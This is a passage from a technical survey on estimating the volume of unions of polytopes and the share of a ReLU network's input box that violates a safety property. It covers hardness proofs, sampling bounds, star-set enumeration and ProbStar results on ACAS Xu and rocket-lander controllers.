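Their own program, *ttc*, keeps the overlapping polytopes and applies the streaming method to them. It estimates the volume of each polytope with a practical form of Gaussian cooling and draws points in it with hit-and-run. Because the streaming method requires finite sets, the theory replaces each polytope with the points inside it from a grid fine enough for their number to reflect the polytope's volume. In ten dimensions, with 100 facets in total and ε = 0.8, this requires the largest ball inside each polytope to have a radius of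 at least about 4,600 grid spacings.

Shaw and colleagues tested *ttc* on 1,131 artificial unions of rotated cubes, simplices and zonotopes (sums of line segments). Each union contained 6 to 42 polytopes in 6 to 34 dimensions. *ttc* solved 1,112 of them within an hour each. SharpSMT solved 145 when it estimated the volumes of its disjoint pieces with PolyVest, and 142 when it computed them exactly with VINCI. Converting a formula into polytopes can take exponential time in theory, but it never took more than 1.2 seconds in these tests.

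The accuracy figures cover only the 142 unions whose exact volume VINCI could compute. On these, *ttc* had a median relative error of 5.9% and a maximum of 39%, well within the target of 80%. VINCI could not compute the volumes of the other 970 unions that *ttc* solved, so the accuracy of *ttc* on them is unknown. When Shaw and colleagues set the target to 10%, *ttc* solved almost as many problems, but its largest error exceeded the target. They also left out SMT-LIB, the standard collection of formulas, because some of its polytopes are so thin that the rival programs computed their volume as zero.

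The proof of *ttc*'s guarantee assumes better samples than the program draws. Like other practical programs, *ttc* uses far shorter walks than the proven bounds require. Shaw and colleagues report n steps for each point, while Banerjee and colleagues give the program's walk length as 1,000n. Even a walk as long as those bounds require would not satisfy the proof's assumptions, because the distribution of its points is guaranteed to be close to uniform only in total variation.

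### The sunflower construction

In November 2026 Banerjee and colleagues proved that this difference matters. Their example uses M bodies arranged like a sunflower. All the bodies contain the same core, and each has a small petal that does not overlap the other petals.

Suppose each petal has 1% of the core's volume, and the sampler for each body returns uniform points from the core but never from the petal. The petal makes up less than 1% of the body, so the sampler is within 0.01 of uniform in total variation. Suppose also that the volume estimate for each body is the core's volume, which is less than 1% too low. With 100 bodies, the petals together have the same volume as the core, so the union has twice the core's volume. But an algorithm would receive the same samples and volume estimates if all 100 bodies were copies of the core.

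No algorithm that relies on these samples and estimates alone can tell the two cases apart, however many points it draws. For a target error of 10%, 23 petals are enough that no answer is acceptable in both cases, since 0.9 × 1.23 is greater than 1.1. Any such algorithm then fails with probability at least 1/2 in one of the cases.

The bodies can be convex polytopes. Banerjee and colleagues start with a regular simplex in M − 1 dimensions, which has M facets, and attach a low pyramid to each facet. The simplex together with any one of the pyramids is convex, which gives M bodies. For 23 bodies, the construction takes 22 dimensions.

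The theorem does not cover algorithms that read the inequalities of a polytope, or algorithms that test membership at points they choose and so might find the petals. The estimators of Karp and Luby and of Meel and colleagues test membership only at sampled points, which would not help here because every point in the core belongs to every body.

Hit-and-run does not usually miss a petal entirely. To see how much its actual errors matter, Banerjee and colleagues ran *ttc* on 20 sunflowers and 26 unions of boxes, with walks of 1,000n steps. The error tended to be larger with more petals and thinner boxes, and it exceeded the 20% target on some instances.

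### A sufficient condition and its cost

To rule out the sunflower problem, Banerjee and colleagues require a sampler's density to be within a factor of 1 ± η of uniform except on a small bad set. This set must contain at most a fraction β of the body's volume, and the sampler must land in it with probability at most 2β. Their algorithm, *Alpona*, uses η = ε/32 and β = ε/(32M), so the bad sets of all M bodies together fill at most a fraction ε/32 of the union. For 23 bodies and ε = 0.1, β is about 0.00014, so a sampler that missed a petal with 1% of the core's volume would not meet this requirement.

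*Alpona* follows the same steps as the streaming algorithm but works directly with continuous bodies, so it needs no grid. When a new body arrives, the algorithm deletes the sampled points inside it, then adds a random number of new points with mean p times the body's estimated volume. The volume estimates need a relative error of at most ε/32. This requirement does not become stricter as M grows, unlike Bringmann and Friedrich's condition. The algorithm keeps at most about (576/ε²) · ln(16M/δ) points at a time. For 100 bodies, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 600,000 points, and the sampler may have to supply up to 60 million over the whole run.

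Banerjee and colleagues prove that hit-and-run satisfies their condition after a number of steps proportional to

n²(R/r)² · [n·log(R/d₀) + log(1/ε) + log M],

where every body contains a ball of radius r and lies in one of radius R, and the walk starts at distance d₀ from the boundary. Ignoring logarithms, the whole algorithm takes about Mn³(R/r)²/ε² membership queries. It is linear in M, compared with M³ in Bringmann and Friedrich's bound, and most of the work goes into sampling. For bodies in isotropic position, combining the proof of the KLS conjecture with Kook and Vempala's bound on the spectral gap would replace the factor (R/r)² with a constant.

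Banerjee and colleagues derive an older bound from Lovász and Vempala's theorem. For 100 five-dimensional cubes and ε = 0.1, that bound is about 10¹⁵ steps per point. The new bound has an unspecified constant and improves on the old one mainly when log M is large compared with n.

The condition on the sampler is easier to satisfy if the bodies overlap only a little. When no point lies in more than τ of the bodies, β = ε/(32τ) is enough. In the ACAS Xu example with four possible violations in each linear region, τ is 4 for any number of regions, apart from shared boundaries. If 10,000 regions contribute four polytopes each, M is 40,000, and the bad sets can be 10,000 times larger than the general condition allows.

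## What carries over from one polytope to a whole network, from 2017

The estimators for unions receive the pieces as input, either in a list or one by one. A ReLU network's weights describe the violating polytopes only implicitly, so the pieces must first be found. For any one activation pattern, a program can write down the inequalities and estimate the polytope's volume in polynomial time. Finding the patterns that contain violations is the hard part, and there may be exponentially many of them.

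A network with a single input can already have too many pieces to list. Let

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2),

which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. Applying t twice gives two such peaks, and applying it L times gives 2ᴸ⁻¹. With 50 layers of two units each, the output exceeds 1/2 on 2⁴⁹ separate intervals, about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. Their total length is exactly 1/2, so the volume can be simple even when no computer could list the pieces.

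A random walk can instead be run on the whole violating region, with the network serving as a membership oracle, since running it on an input shows whether that input violates the property. The walk needs a violating input to start from, and its guarantees require the region to be convex. If the region consists of separate pieces, a ball walk with short steps never leaves the piece where it started.

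Some networks keep enough convexity for the earlier algorithms to work. If all the weights after the first layer are non-negative, the network computes a convex function, so the inputs on which its output stays below a threshold form a convex set. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) treats this case separately. The two-unit network from the first worked example has such weights. Its violating region is C-shaped, but its safe region is convex and covers 11/16 of the square. A random walk could therefore estimate the safe volume with a small relative error, although this would be of little use for estimating the violating volume if that is tiny.

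### Approximating the volume would decide verification

Suppose an input x in the box violates the property when f(x) > 0, where f is the function the network computes. Because f is continuous, if it is positive at x, it is also positive on a small ball around x. Part of that ball lies inside the box and has positive volume, even if x is on the boundary of the box. The violating region therefore has positive volume exactly when it contains at least one input.

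Checking whether an (ε, δ)-approximation of the violating volume is zero answers the verification question correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as ε is below 1. If there are no violations, the true volume is 0, and the only number within a factor 1 ± ε of 0 is 0 itself. If there is a violation, the estimate must be at least 1 − ε times a positive number, so it is positive. Much worse approximations also work, since even an estimate within a factor of a trillion separates zero from non-zero.

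The inequality that defines a violation has to be strict. If f(x) = −|x − 1/2| and a violation means f(x) ≥ 0, the only violating input is 1/2. The violating set then has length 0, so a volume algorithm correctly returns 0 even though a violation exists.

Katz and co-authors claimed in *Reluplex* that verification is NP-complete, with a proof that turns logical formulas into networks. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in the proof and repaired them, so the result stands. One flaw is in the step meant to force every input close to 0 or 1. For a small number h, the proof requires max(0, h − x) + max(0, x − 1 + h) to lie between 0 and h. Every x from 0 to 1 meets this condition, even x = 1/2, where the sum is 0. Requiring the sum to equal h would force x to be exactly 0 or 1, but the violating inputs would then be isolated points, with volume 0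 whether or not the formula had a solution.

A construction by Stargalla and colleagues, which they use to study the number of linear regions, provides the strict inequality that the volume argument needs. Take a formula with d variables in which every clause is a list of conditions joined by "or", and all the clauses must hold. On the unit cube, let

f(x) = 1/(d + 1) − (sum of the distances from each xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1) − (sum of the clause penalties).

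The penalty for "x₁ or not x₂" is max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂)), and other clauses follow the same pattern. A single hidden layer can compute all these penalties.

If an assignment of zeros and ones satisfies the formula, all the distances and penalties are 0 there, so f is positive. Conversely, suppose f(x) > 0. Every coordinate must then be within 1/(d + 1) of 0 or 1, so we can round it. If the rounded assignment broke a clause, each of its at most d terms would be below 1/(d + 1) at x. The penalty would then be more than 1 − d/(d + 1) = 1/(d + 1), and f(x) would be negative. So the rounded assignment satisfies the formula.

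For the formula "(not x₁) and (x₁ or x₂)", the violating region is a small quadrilateral at the corner (0, 1), with area 1/54. Adding the clause "x₁ or not x₂" leaves the formula without a solution, and the area drops to exactly 0. With many variables, telling these two cases apart is NP-complete. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and no constant terms.

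An efficient (ε, δ)-approximation of violating volume would therefore give an efficient randomized algorithm for every problem in NP, which most researchers believe is impossible. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) had noted that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a constant-factor approximation unless P = NP. The argument above extends this to randomized algorithms and to any factor. For a single explicit polytope, by contrast, computing the exact volume is hard, but randomized algorithms can approximate it efficiently.

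Stargalla and colleagues also build a network with three hidden layers in which every satisfying assignment produces a piece of the violating region, all of the same shape. Inside the unit cube, each piece is a corner simplex of volume rᵈ/d!, where r = 1/((d + 1)(dm + 1)), d is the number of variables and m is the number of clauses. Dividing the violating volume by rᵈ/d! gives the number of solutions, so computing this volume exactly is #P-hard. With d = 10 and m = 40, each piece has a volume of about 10⁻⁴³.

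### Sampling with an additive error

None of this prevents an estimate with a small additive error. As with a single body, one can draw N uniformly random points from the box and report the fraction that violate the property. By Hoeffding's inequality, which *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) gives for sums of independent bounded variables, the fraction is too high by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2ε²N). The same bound holds for a fraction that is too low, so the total probability of a larger error is at most 2e^(−2ε²N). This is no more than δ if

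N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.01, 26,492 points are enough. This number does not depend on how many inputs or linear regions the network has, and the violating region need not be convex or connected. A network with 100,000 inputs needs as many points as one with five, although each run of the larger network takes longer.

The formula must hold for shares near one half, where random error is largest, so it is pessimistic for small shares. For the ACAS Xu network that fails on 0.15% of its box, about 40 of 26,492 points would be violations, giving a typical relative error of about 1/√40, or 16%.

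If the share is one in a billion, there is a 99.997% chance that none of the 26,492 points is a violation. The program then reports 0, which is well within the permitted additive error even though violations exist. In general, the probability that N points all miss a region with share q is at most e^(−qN), a bound that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) applies to the errors of a classifier. Finding at least one violation with 99% probability takes about 4.6 billion points, and estimating the share with a typical error of 10% takes 100 billion.

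Such a rare failure can still matter. If 1,000 controllers each made ten decisions a second on uniformly distributed inputs, they would make a billion decisions every 28 hours, and on average one of those would be a violation.

A sample without violations puts an upper limit on the violating share. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule that if ln δ / ln R random points from a box all have the desired output, then, with confidence 1 − δ, at least a fraction R of the box does too. For R = 99.9% and δ = 1%, this takes 4,603 points in any dimension. With the same δ, covering all but one billionth of the box takes 4.6 billion points. No number of points can guarantee 100%, so sampling alone cannot show that a box is free of violations.

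### Enumerating regions when the number of inputs is fixed

The hardness proof uses one input per logical variable, so it does not rule out efficient methods for networks with few inputs. Let d be the number of inputs, n the width of the network (the largest number of units in a hidden layer) and ℓ the number of layers, including the output layer.

The units of the first layer switch on or off at n hyperplanes. In d dimensions, n hyperplanes cut space into at most

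C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, j) is again the number of ways to choose j objects out of n. For fixed d, this grows like nᵈ instead of 2ⁿ. With 50 units and five inputs, it is 2,369,936, compared with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Within each piece, the inputs to the second layer's units are again linear, so that layer cuts each piece into at most as many parts, and so on through the ℓ − 1 hidden layers. The number of linear regions is therefore at most of order n^((ℓ−1)d).

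Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that enumerates the regions in this way. For each region found so far, it lists the pieces into which the next layer's hyperplanes divide space. It uses linear programming to discard any piece whose overlap with the region has zero volume, and it stores the inequalities and linear formula for each remaining piece. The running time is n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the input length. One more linear program per region then determines whether the region contains a violation.

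The same enumeration gives the exact violating volume. Exact volume algorithms take polynomial time for each polytope when d is fixed, so the whole computation takes polynomial time when the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed.

The polynomial can still be enormous. For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, n^((ℓ−1)d) is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. The sharper bound of 2,369,936 pieces per layer, multiplied over the six layers, gives a bound of about 2 × 10³⁸ regions.

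These are upper bounds, and trained networks can have far fewer regions. Xu and colleagues trained a network with 20 hidden units that has 91 regions in its input square, against a bound of 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 for the whole plane. Their network with layers of 10 and 5 units has 41, against a bound of 56 × 16 = 896. Some of the gap arises because many regions of the plane lie outside the square. Both networks are tiny, so they don't show how the gap changes in larger ones.

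Predicting how many regions an enumeration will find is also hard. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting linear regions is #P-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can approximate the count for deeper networks even within an exponential factor, if neighbouring pieces that share a formula count as one region.

### Why the dimension stays in the exponent

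An algorithm whose running time grew like 2ᵈ · S², where S is the length of the input, would be far faster than one whose running time grew like Sᵈ. For S = 10,000 and d = 10, 2ᵈ · S² is about 10¹¹, while Sᵈ is 10⁴⁰. Whether such an algorithm exists for verification was posed as an open problem at a 2025 conference, and Froese and colleagues have since shown that one almost certainly does not.

Their result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the time needed to decide whether a logical formula with at most three literals per clause can be satisfied grows exponentially with the number of variables. Under this assumption, no algorithm decides whether f(x) > 0 for some x in time ρ(d) · Sᵒ⁽ᵈ⁾, whatever the function ρ. The exponent of S must therefore grow at least in proportion to d, even for networks with one hidden layer. For a fixed number of inputs, the exponent must also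 grow at least in proportion to the number of layers, so enumerating the regions is close to the best possible method in the worst case.

The proof for one hidden layer starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose vertices have k colours contains k vertices, one of each colour, that are all joined to one another. The network has only k inputs, one per colour, and each input's value selects a vertex of its colour. Each vertex is labelled with a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum. If the first colour has vertices labelled 1 and 2 and the second has vertices labelled 4 and 8, a sum of 10 can only come from 2 and 8.

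The network adds up functions with values between 0 and 1. For each colour, one function has a narrow peak of height 1 at every vertex number. For each pair of colours, another peaks wherever the sum of the two inputs matches an edge of the graph. With three colours there are six functions. If the graph contains the required triangle, they all reach 1 at the corresponding input. Otherwise, at every input at least one of them is 0, so the total is at most 5. Subtracting 5 gives an output that is positive somewhere exactly when the triangle exists. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that finding k vertices connected in this way takes time with an exponent proportional to k, and here k equals d.

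Because the inequality is strict, the same limits apply to approximating the violating volume within any factor, provided the hypothesis also holds for randomized algorithms.

Froese and colleagues proved that if the depth can grow, deciding whether f(x) > 0 for some x is NP-hard even with one input. A single number can encode many choices in its digits, and successive layers can extract the digits one at a time. Approximating the total length of the violating intervals is therefore NP-hard too.

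Bournez, Cohen and colleagues proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) that verification with one input in [0, 1] is NP-complete even if every layer has only four units. They encode a truth assignment as a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for "true" and 3 for "false". Numbers whose first digit is 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those whose first digit is 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. The gap between these ranges allows a continuous function to read the digit. A subnetwork of width 2 outputs zero only near numbers that encode an assignment, which prevents other inputs from counting as solutions.

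Verification takes polynomial time for networks with one unit per layer, and its complexity is open for two and three units per layer. Bournez and colleagues also show that counting the inputs with output zero is #P-complete for three units per layer if only valid encodings count as inputs. Whether a similar result holds for all real inputs in [0, 1] is open.

### Splitting the input box

Another approach divides the input box into smaller boxes and classifies each as safe, violating or mixed. Dividing every input's range into ten parts gives 10⁵ boxes for five inputs, which is manageable, but the mixed boxes leave part of the volume undecided. With k parts per input, a flat boundary that crosses the whole box typically passes through at least 1/k of the small boxes. Reducing the undecided share to 1% therefore takes about 100 parts per input, or 10¹⁰ boxes for five inputs. A program that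 subdivides only the mixed boxes avoids most of these, but about 10⁸ still lie along the boundary.

For a 28 × 28 image, with one input per pixel, halving every pixel's range gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. Splitting one pixel at a time only delays the problem. After 30 rounds of halving every box, there are about a billion boxes. That is enough to divide each range into 64 parts when there are five inputs, but with 784 inputs each box still spans the full range of at least 754 pixels.

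## Summing region volumes from exact reachability, 2017 to 2026

Exact reachability methods avoid undecided boxes by splitting the input box along the boundaries where units switch on or off, so that each final piece lies in a single linear region. These methods were designed to find every output a network can produce from a given set of inputs, but measuring violations requires the inputs that cause them. Star sets keep track of both inputs and outputs.

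### Passing a star set through a layer

A star set stores a polytope as a centre c, basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ and linear constraints on their coefficients. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define it as the set of points

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ with Pα ≤ q,

where the matrix P and the vector q hold the constraints. For an input box, c is the midpoint, each axis has one basis vector, and the constraints keep each coefficient within an interval.

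*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) describes the exact algorithm for ReLU networks. In a layer with weights W and constants b, it proceeds as follows:

1. Replace c with Wc + b and each basis vector v with Wv. The constraints on α stay the same.
2. Take the first unit. Its input z is now a linear function of α, so two linear programs find its minimum and maximum over the star.
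3. If the minimum is at least 0, the unit is on and nothing changes. If the maximum is at most 0, the unit is off, so set its entry in the centre and in every basis vector to 0.
4. If z can have either sign, split the star in two. One copy gets the constraint z ≥ 0 and keeps its entries. The other gets z ≤ 0, and the unit's entries become 0.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next unit, on every star.

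After the last layer, the violation condition adds more linear constraints on α, and another linear program finds and drops the stars that have become empty.

The layers change the centre and the basis vectors, but the coefficients α still refer to the original input. For an input box with centre c₀ and a matrix of basis vectors V₀, α represents the input c₀ + V₀α. The constraints on α in a surviving star therefore describe a polytope of violating inputs. The polytope's share of the input box is its volume divided by the volume of the original set of coefficients.

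These shares add up without double counting, because a unit whose input is zero throughout a region never causes a split.

### The two-unit network, split by split

The opening example was f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the unit square, where a point violates the property if f(x) is at least 1/2. The square is a star with centre (1/2, 1/2), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coefficients α₁ and α₂ between −1/2 and 1/2. The first layer moves the centre to (0, 0) and turns the basis vectors into (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the units' inputs are α₁ + α₂ and α₁ − α₂.

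The first unit's input ranges from −1 to 1, so the star splits. On each half, the second unit's input also ranges from −1 to 1, so both halves split again. The output is the sum of the two entries.

| First unit | Second unit | Basis vectors after the layer | Output | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 2α₁ | α₁ ≥ 1/4 |
| on | off | (1, 0), (1, 0) | α₁ + α₂ | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1/2 |
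| off | on | (0, 1), (0, −1) | α₁ − α₂ | α₁ − α₂ ≥ 1/2 |
| off | off | (0, 0), (0, 0) | 0 | impossible |

Since x₁ = 1/2 + α₁ and x₂ = 1/2 + α₂, the conditions are x₁ ≥ 3/4, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3/2 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1/2. They give the three pieces that together cover 5/16 of the square.

The size of an output set does not determine the share of inputs that map to it. For example, the last star maps a quarter of the square to the single output 0, which has length zero.

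### Polyhedra, vertices and neighbouring regions

An earlier approach passed ordinary polyhedra through the network. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) proves that if the input set is a union of polyhedra, so is the output set of every layer. Computing these output sets is difficult because switching a unit off projects a polyhedron onto a hyperplane, and projection is hard for a polyhedron given by inequalities. With a star set, the same projection only requires setting some entries to zero.

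Star sets don't include vertices, however, so an exact volume algorithm may have to find them afterwards. *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, lists facet–vertex incidence methods among the alternatives. These methods store each polytope's vertices throughout, along with a table of which vertices lie on which facets.

Testing a unit then requires no linear programs, because a linear function on a polytope reaches its minimum and maximum at vertices. If the unit's input is positive at some vertices and negative at others, the polytope splits, and every edge between a positive and a negative vertex contributes a new vertex. In the example, the right triangle has corners (1/2, 1/2), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The violation boundary x₁ = 3/4 crosses two of its edges, at (3/4, 1/4) and (3/4, 3/4). These two points and the corners (1, 0) and (1, 1) are the vertices of the violating trapezoid. Cohen and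 Hickey's volume algorithm needs this kind of table.

A face lattice stores the faces of every dimension and which faces contain which others. This makes edges easy to find but takes more memory.

| Input box | Facets | Vertices | Faces of all dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs | 10 | 32 | 243 |
| 9 inputs | 18 | 512 | 19,683 |
| 20 inputs | 40 | 1,048,576 | about 3.5 billion |

Vertex methods therefore suit networks with few inputs. For an image with 784 pixels, even the initial box has too many vertices to store.

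Region traversal, the approach of Xu and colleagues, starts from the linear region that contains a given input. Linear programs determine which of the region's inequalities form its facets. Crossing a facet usually changes the state of one unit, which gives the activation pattern of the neighbouring region. In the two-unit network, a traversal from the right triangle reaches the top and bottom triangles in one step and the left triangle in two. The search must also pass through safe regions, because the violating region may consist of separate pieces.

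Traversal gives useful bounds even if it stops early. If the regions visited so far contain violating inputs that fill 2% of the box and safe inputs that fill 90%, the true violation rate is between 2% and 10%. However, traversal must solve a separate set of linear programs for each region, whereas a layer-by-layer method can determine a unit's sign for thousands of later regions at once.

### Gaussian probability in place of volume

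The most detailed published measurements from this kind of enumeration are Gaussian probabilities rather than uniform volumes. They come from ProbStar, a method introduced in 2023. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines a ProbStar as a star set whose coefficients α have a Gaussian distribution. Its probability is the integral of the Gaussian density over the polytope Cα ≤ d, where C and d define the constraints on α.

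In the ProbStar experiments, each input's mean is the centre of its range and its standard deviation is one sixth of the range's length, so the range extends three standard deviations on either side of the mean. The range contains 99.73% of the probability for one input, and the box formed by the ranges of five independent inputs contains 0.9973⁵, or 98.66%. The method drops the probability outside the box without rescaling, so even if every point in the box is a violation, the computed violation probability is 0.9866 rather than 1.

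This weighting can change the answer greatly. With five inputs, a central box with a third of the full side length fills 0.4% of the volume but holds about 15% of the probability. A corner box covering the outermost sixth of each input's range on one side fills 1/7,776 of the volume but holds only about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ of the probability. Violations in that corner therefore get almost 30,000 times less weight under the Gaussian than under the uniform distribution.

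The same stars could also give uniform volumes if the method computed each polytope's volume instead of its Gaussian integral. One ACAS Xu query described below has 80,621 violating polytopes in five dimensions. In Enge's tests, Lawrence's formula took 0.15 seconds for a random ten-dimensional polytope. At that speed, computing all the volumes for the query would take less than three and a half hours on one processor core.

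### Results on ACAS Xu and the rocket lander

*A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (Goubault and Putot, 2024) reprints the 2023 ProbStar results and compares them with its own method, which divides the inputs into many small boxes and computes guaranteed bounds on the outputs from each. The table gives the violation probabilities for φ₂, the rule against giving "clear of conflict" the highest score. The method uses 600,000 boxes for this rule. The filtered runs discard stars with a probability below 10⁻⁵.

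| Network | ProbStar "exact" (%) | Time (s) | ProbStar filtered (%) | Time (s) | Goubault and Putot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0.0019 | 1,424 | 0.0003–5.28 | 207 | 0–2.00 |
| 2-2 | 3.54 | 2,103 | 1.95–9.4 | 299 | 0.42–8.09 |
| 2-9 | 0.10 | 4,561 | 0.03–10.7 | 505 | 0–7.75 |
| 3-1 | 4.45 | 1,086 | 3.05–7.26 | 203 | 1.65–8.79 |
| 3-6 | 3.36 | 5,224 | 2.08–10.7 | 452 | 1.67–11.1 |
| 3-7 | 0.40 | 2,598 | 0.23–7.5 | 331 | 0.006–13.6 |
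| 4-1 | 0.23 | 1,871 | 0.10–7.16 | 305 | 0.001–5.35 |
| 4-7 | 4.10 | 3,408 | 2.08–10.8 | 419 | 1.29–10.6 |
| 5-3 | 0.0000002 | 419 | 0.0000002–3.26 | 140 | 0–3.94 |

Goubault and Putot's method took 40 to 52 seconds per network. All nine networks violate φ₂, but their probabilities of violating it differ by a factor of more than 20 million if the smallest values are accurate.

The StarV tool, presented in 2025, repeats such measurements and reports how many sets they involve. For φ₂ on network 1-6, it took 1,287 seconds on 16 cores to find 376,352 output sets, 80,621 of which contained violations. The count is far below the theoretical bound of about 2 × 10³⁸ regions, partly because φ₂ covers only part of the input space. The verifier nnenum, which only had to find one violation, finished in 1.6 seconds. Tran and colleagues computed bounds for 90 ACAS Xu queries in about 24 hours.

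The second benchmark consists of controllers for landing a rocket on a platform at sea. They have nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 units, and two properties require them to counter a tilt to the right or left. Goubault and Putot trace these networks to a 2022 paper by Yang and colleagues on network repair, the retraining or adjusting of a network to remove its violations. Enumeration suits repair because the violating polytopes show where the network needs to change, and their total volume can measure progress.

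| Network and tilt | "Exact" probability | Time (s) | Upper bound, filter 10⁻⁵ | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, right | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 5,904 | 6.7% | 1,159 |
| 0, left | 0 | 13,133 | 10.5% | 2,216 |
| 1, right | 8.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 5,164 | 5.4% | 1,230 |
| 1, left | 0 | 1,496 | 1.6% | 449 |

The longest of these runs took over three and a half hours, although the networks have only a third as many units as an ACAS Xu network.

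### How accurate the "exact" probabilities are

ProbStar enumerates stars exactly, apart from rounding, but computes each star's probability by numerical integration, which adds error. Two ACAS Xu queries allow a direct check because every input in the box is a violation. For property φ₃ on network 1-7, the correct result is 0.9973⁵ = 0.98657. The 2023 paper gave 0.97687, about 1% too low, while StarV gives the correct value. For φ₄ on network 1-9, one of the five inputs is fixed, so the correct result is 0.9973⁴ = 0.98924, which both the 2023 paper and StarV give.

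The filtered bounds are less reliable on these queries. They should contain the true value, but the 2023 upper bounds for φ₃ (0.9804) and φ₄ (0.98) are below it, and StarV's upper bound for φ₃ (0.9853) is slightly below it.

Small probabilities can be wrong by a much larger factor. For φ₂ on network 1-6, the 2023 paper gave 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ and StarV gives 9.1 × 10⁻⁶, although both numbers are supposed to be exact. Tran and colleagues also drew ten million random inputs and estimated a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to four violations. If StarV's number were right, there would be about 91 on average. If the sample came from the same distribution, chance cannot plausibly explain the difference, and the true probability is probably between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. Even StarV's filtered lower bound, 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, is then too high.

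Numerical integration could easily cause such an error. The sum has 80,621 terms, so overestimating each by an average of 10⁻¹⁰ would account for the gap. The tiny values for network 5-3 and the rocket lander may have the same problem.

The larger ACAS Xu probabilities have better support. All nine "exact" values for φ₂ lie within both Goubault and Putot's guaranteed intervals and the intervals that Li and colleagues computed by dividing the input space into safe, unsafe and undecided boxes. But these intervals are wide, and for network 3-1 they confirm only that the probability is between about 2.8% and 7.7%.

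Li and colleagues describe φ₂ in reverse, but they seem to have tested the ordinary property, so their numbers are probably still comparable. Their ProbStar bounds match the 2023 bounds for the ordinary property on eight of the nine networks, once one adds the 1.34% of probability outside the box to the upper bound on violations. On network 1-6 the upper bounds also match, but the lower bounds are 0.0028 and 0.0000028, which looks like a misprint.

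Tran's extension of ProbStar to behaviour over time also contains an inconsistency. In one example, a car with automatic cruise control gets too close to the car ahead and stays too close for the next five steps. Tran gives the probability that this begins within 20 steps as 1.9%, but within 30 steps as only 1.2%. With the same set-up, the probability cannot fall as the period gets longer. The stars can overlap in this application, so the calculation also involves inclusion–exclusion, which is sensitive to small errors.

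### Discarding unlikely stars

Without numerical errors, filtering gives valid bounds on the violation probability. The probability of the violating parts of the remaining stars is a lower bound. Adding the total probability of the discarded stars gives an upper bound, because those stars could consist entirely of violations.

For φ₂ on network 1-6, StarV's filter reduces the number of output sets from 376,352 to 4,874 and the time from 1,287 to 228 seconds. The remaining 1.3% of the sets hold about 95% of the box's probability, but the discarded 5% is thousands of times larger than the violation probability. The resulting interval for the violation probability, from 0.0004% to 5.4%, therefore has a very loose upper bound.

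A lower threshold would tighten the interval but save less time. A threshold of 10⁻⁵ gives no useful bound in advance on the discarded probability, because 376,352 stars with probabilities just below it would total more than 3. The threshold would have to be about 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ to ensure that the discarded stars hold at most 1% of the probability.

Raising the threshold quickly makes the bounds too wide to be useful. When Li and colleagues ran ProbStar on the rocket lander with a threshold of 10⁻³, the intervals were 36 to 83 percentage points wide. Their own method took less time and produced intervals of 8 to 65 points, but it also left much of the probability undecided with nine inputs.

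The timing comparison on ACAS Xu needs some caution. ProbStar's listed time without parallel computing is 8.996 times its parallel time on all nine networks. Separate measurements would be unlikely to give such a constant ratio, so one set of times was probably calculated from the other.

### Where enumeration stops

The number of stars depends mainly on how many units are unstable, meaning that their sign changes somewhere in the input box. Each unstable unit can double the number of stars, so 20 can produce about a million stars and 40 about a trillion. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) gives a worst case of 2ᴺ sets for one layer of N units in an image network.

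A large network can therefore be easy to enumerate if the input box is so small that few units are unstable, but the volumes of the pieces may still be hard to compute. With 784 varying pixels, each star is a 784-dimensional polytope, which has far too many dimensions for general exact volume algorithms. A random walk could estimate its volume instead. Since the pieces don't overlap, their volumes can be added, and if each estimate is within 10% of the true volume, so is the total.

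The ProbStar measurements above stop at 300 units with five inputs and 100 units with nine. Yes-or-no verification can handle much larger networks with many more varying inputs. StarV used approximate stars, which avoid splitting, to verify properties of VGG16, a large image classifier, while 3,000 pixels varied by a tiny amount. Tumlin and colleagues extend star sets to video, graphs and changes in a network's weights, and add a sampling-based mode for networks where exact analysis is infeasible. Their list of supported analyses doesn't include measuring violating volume.

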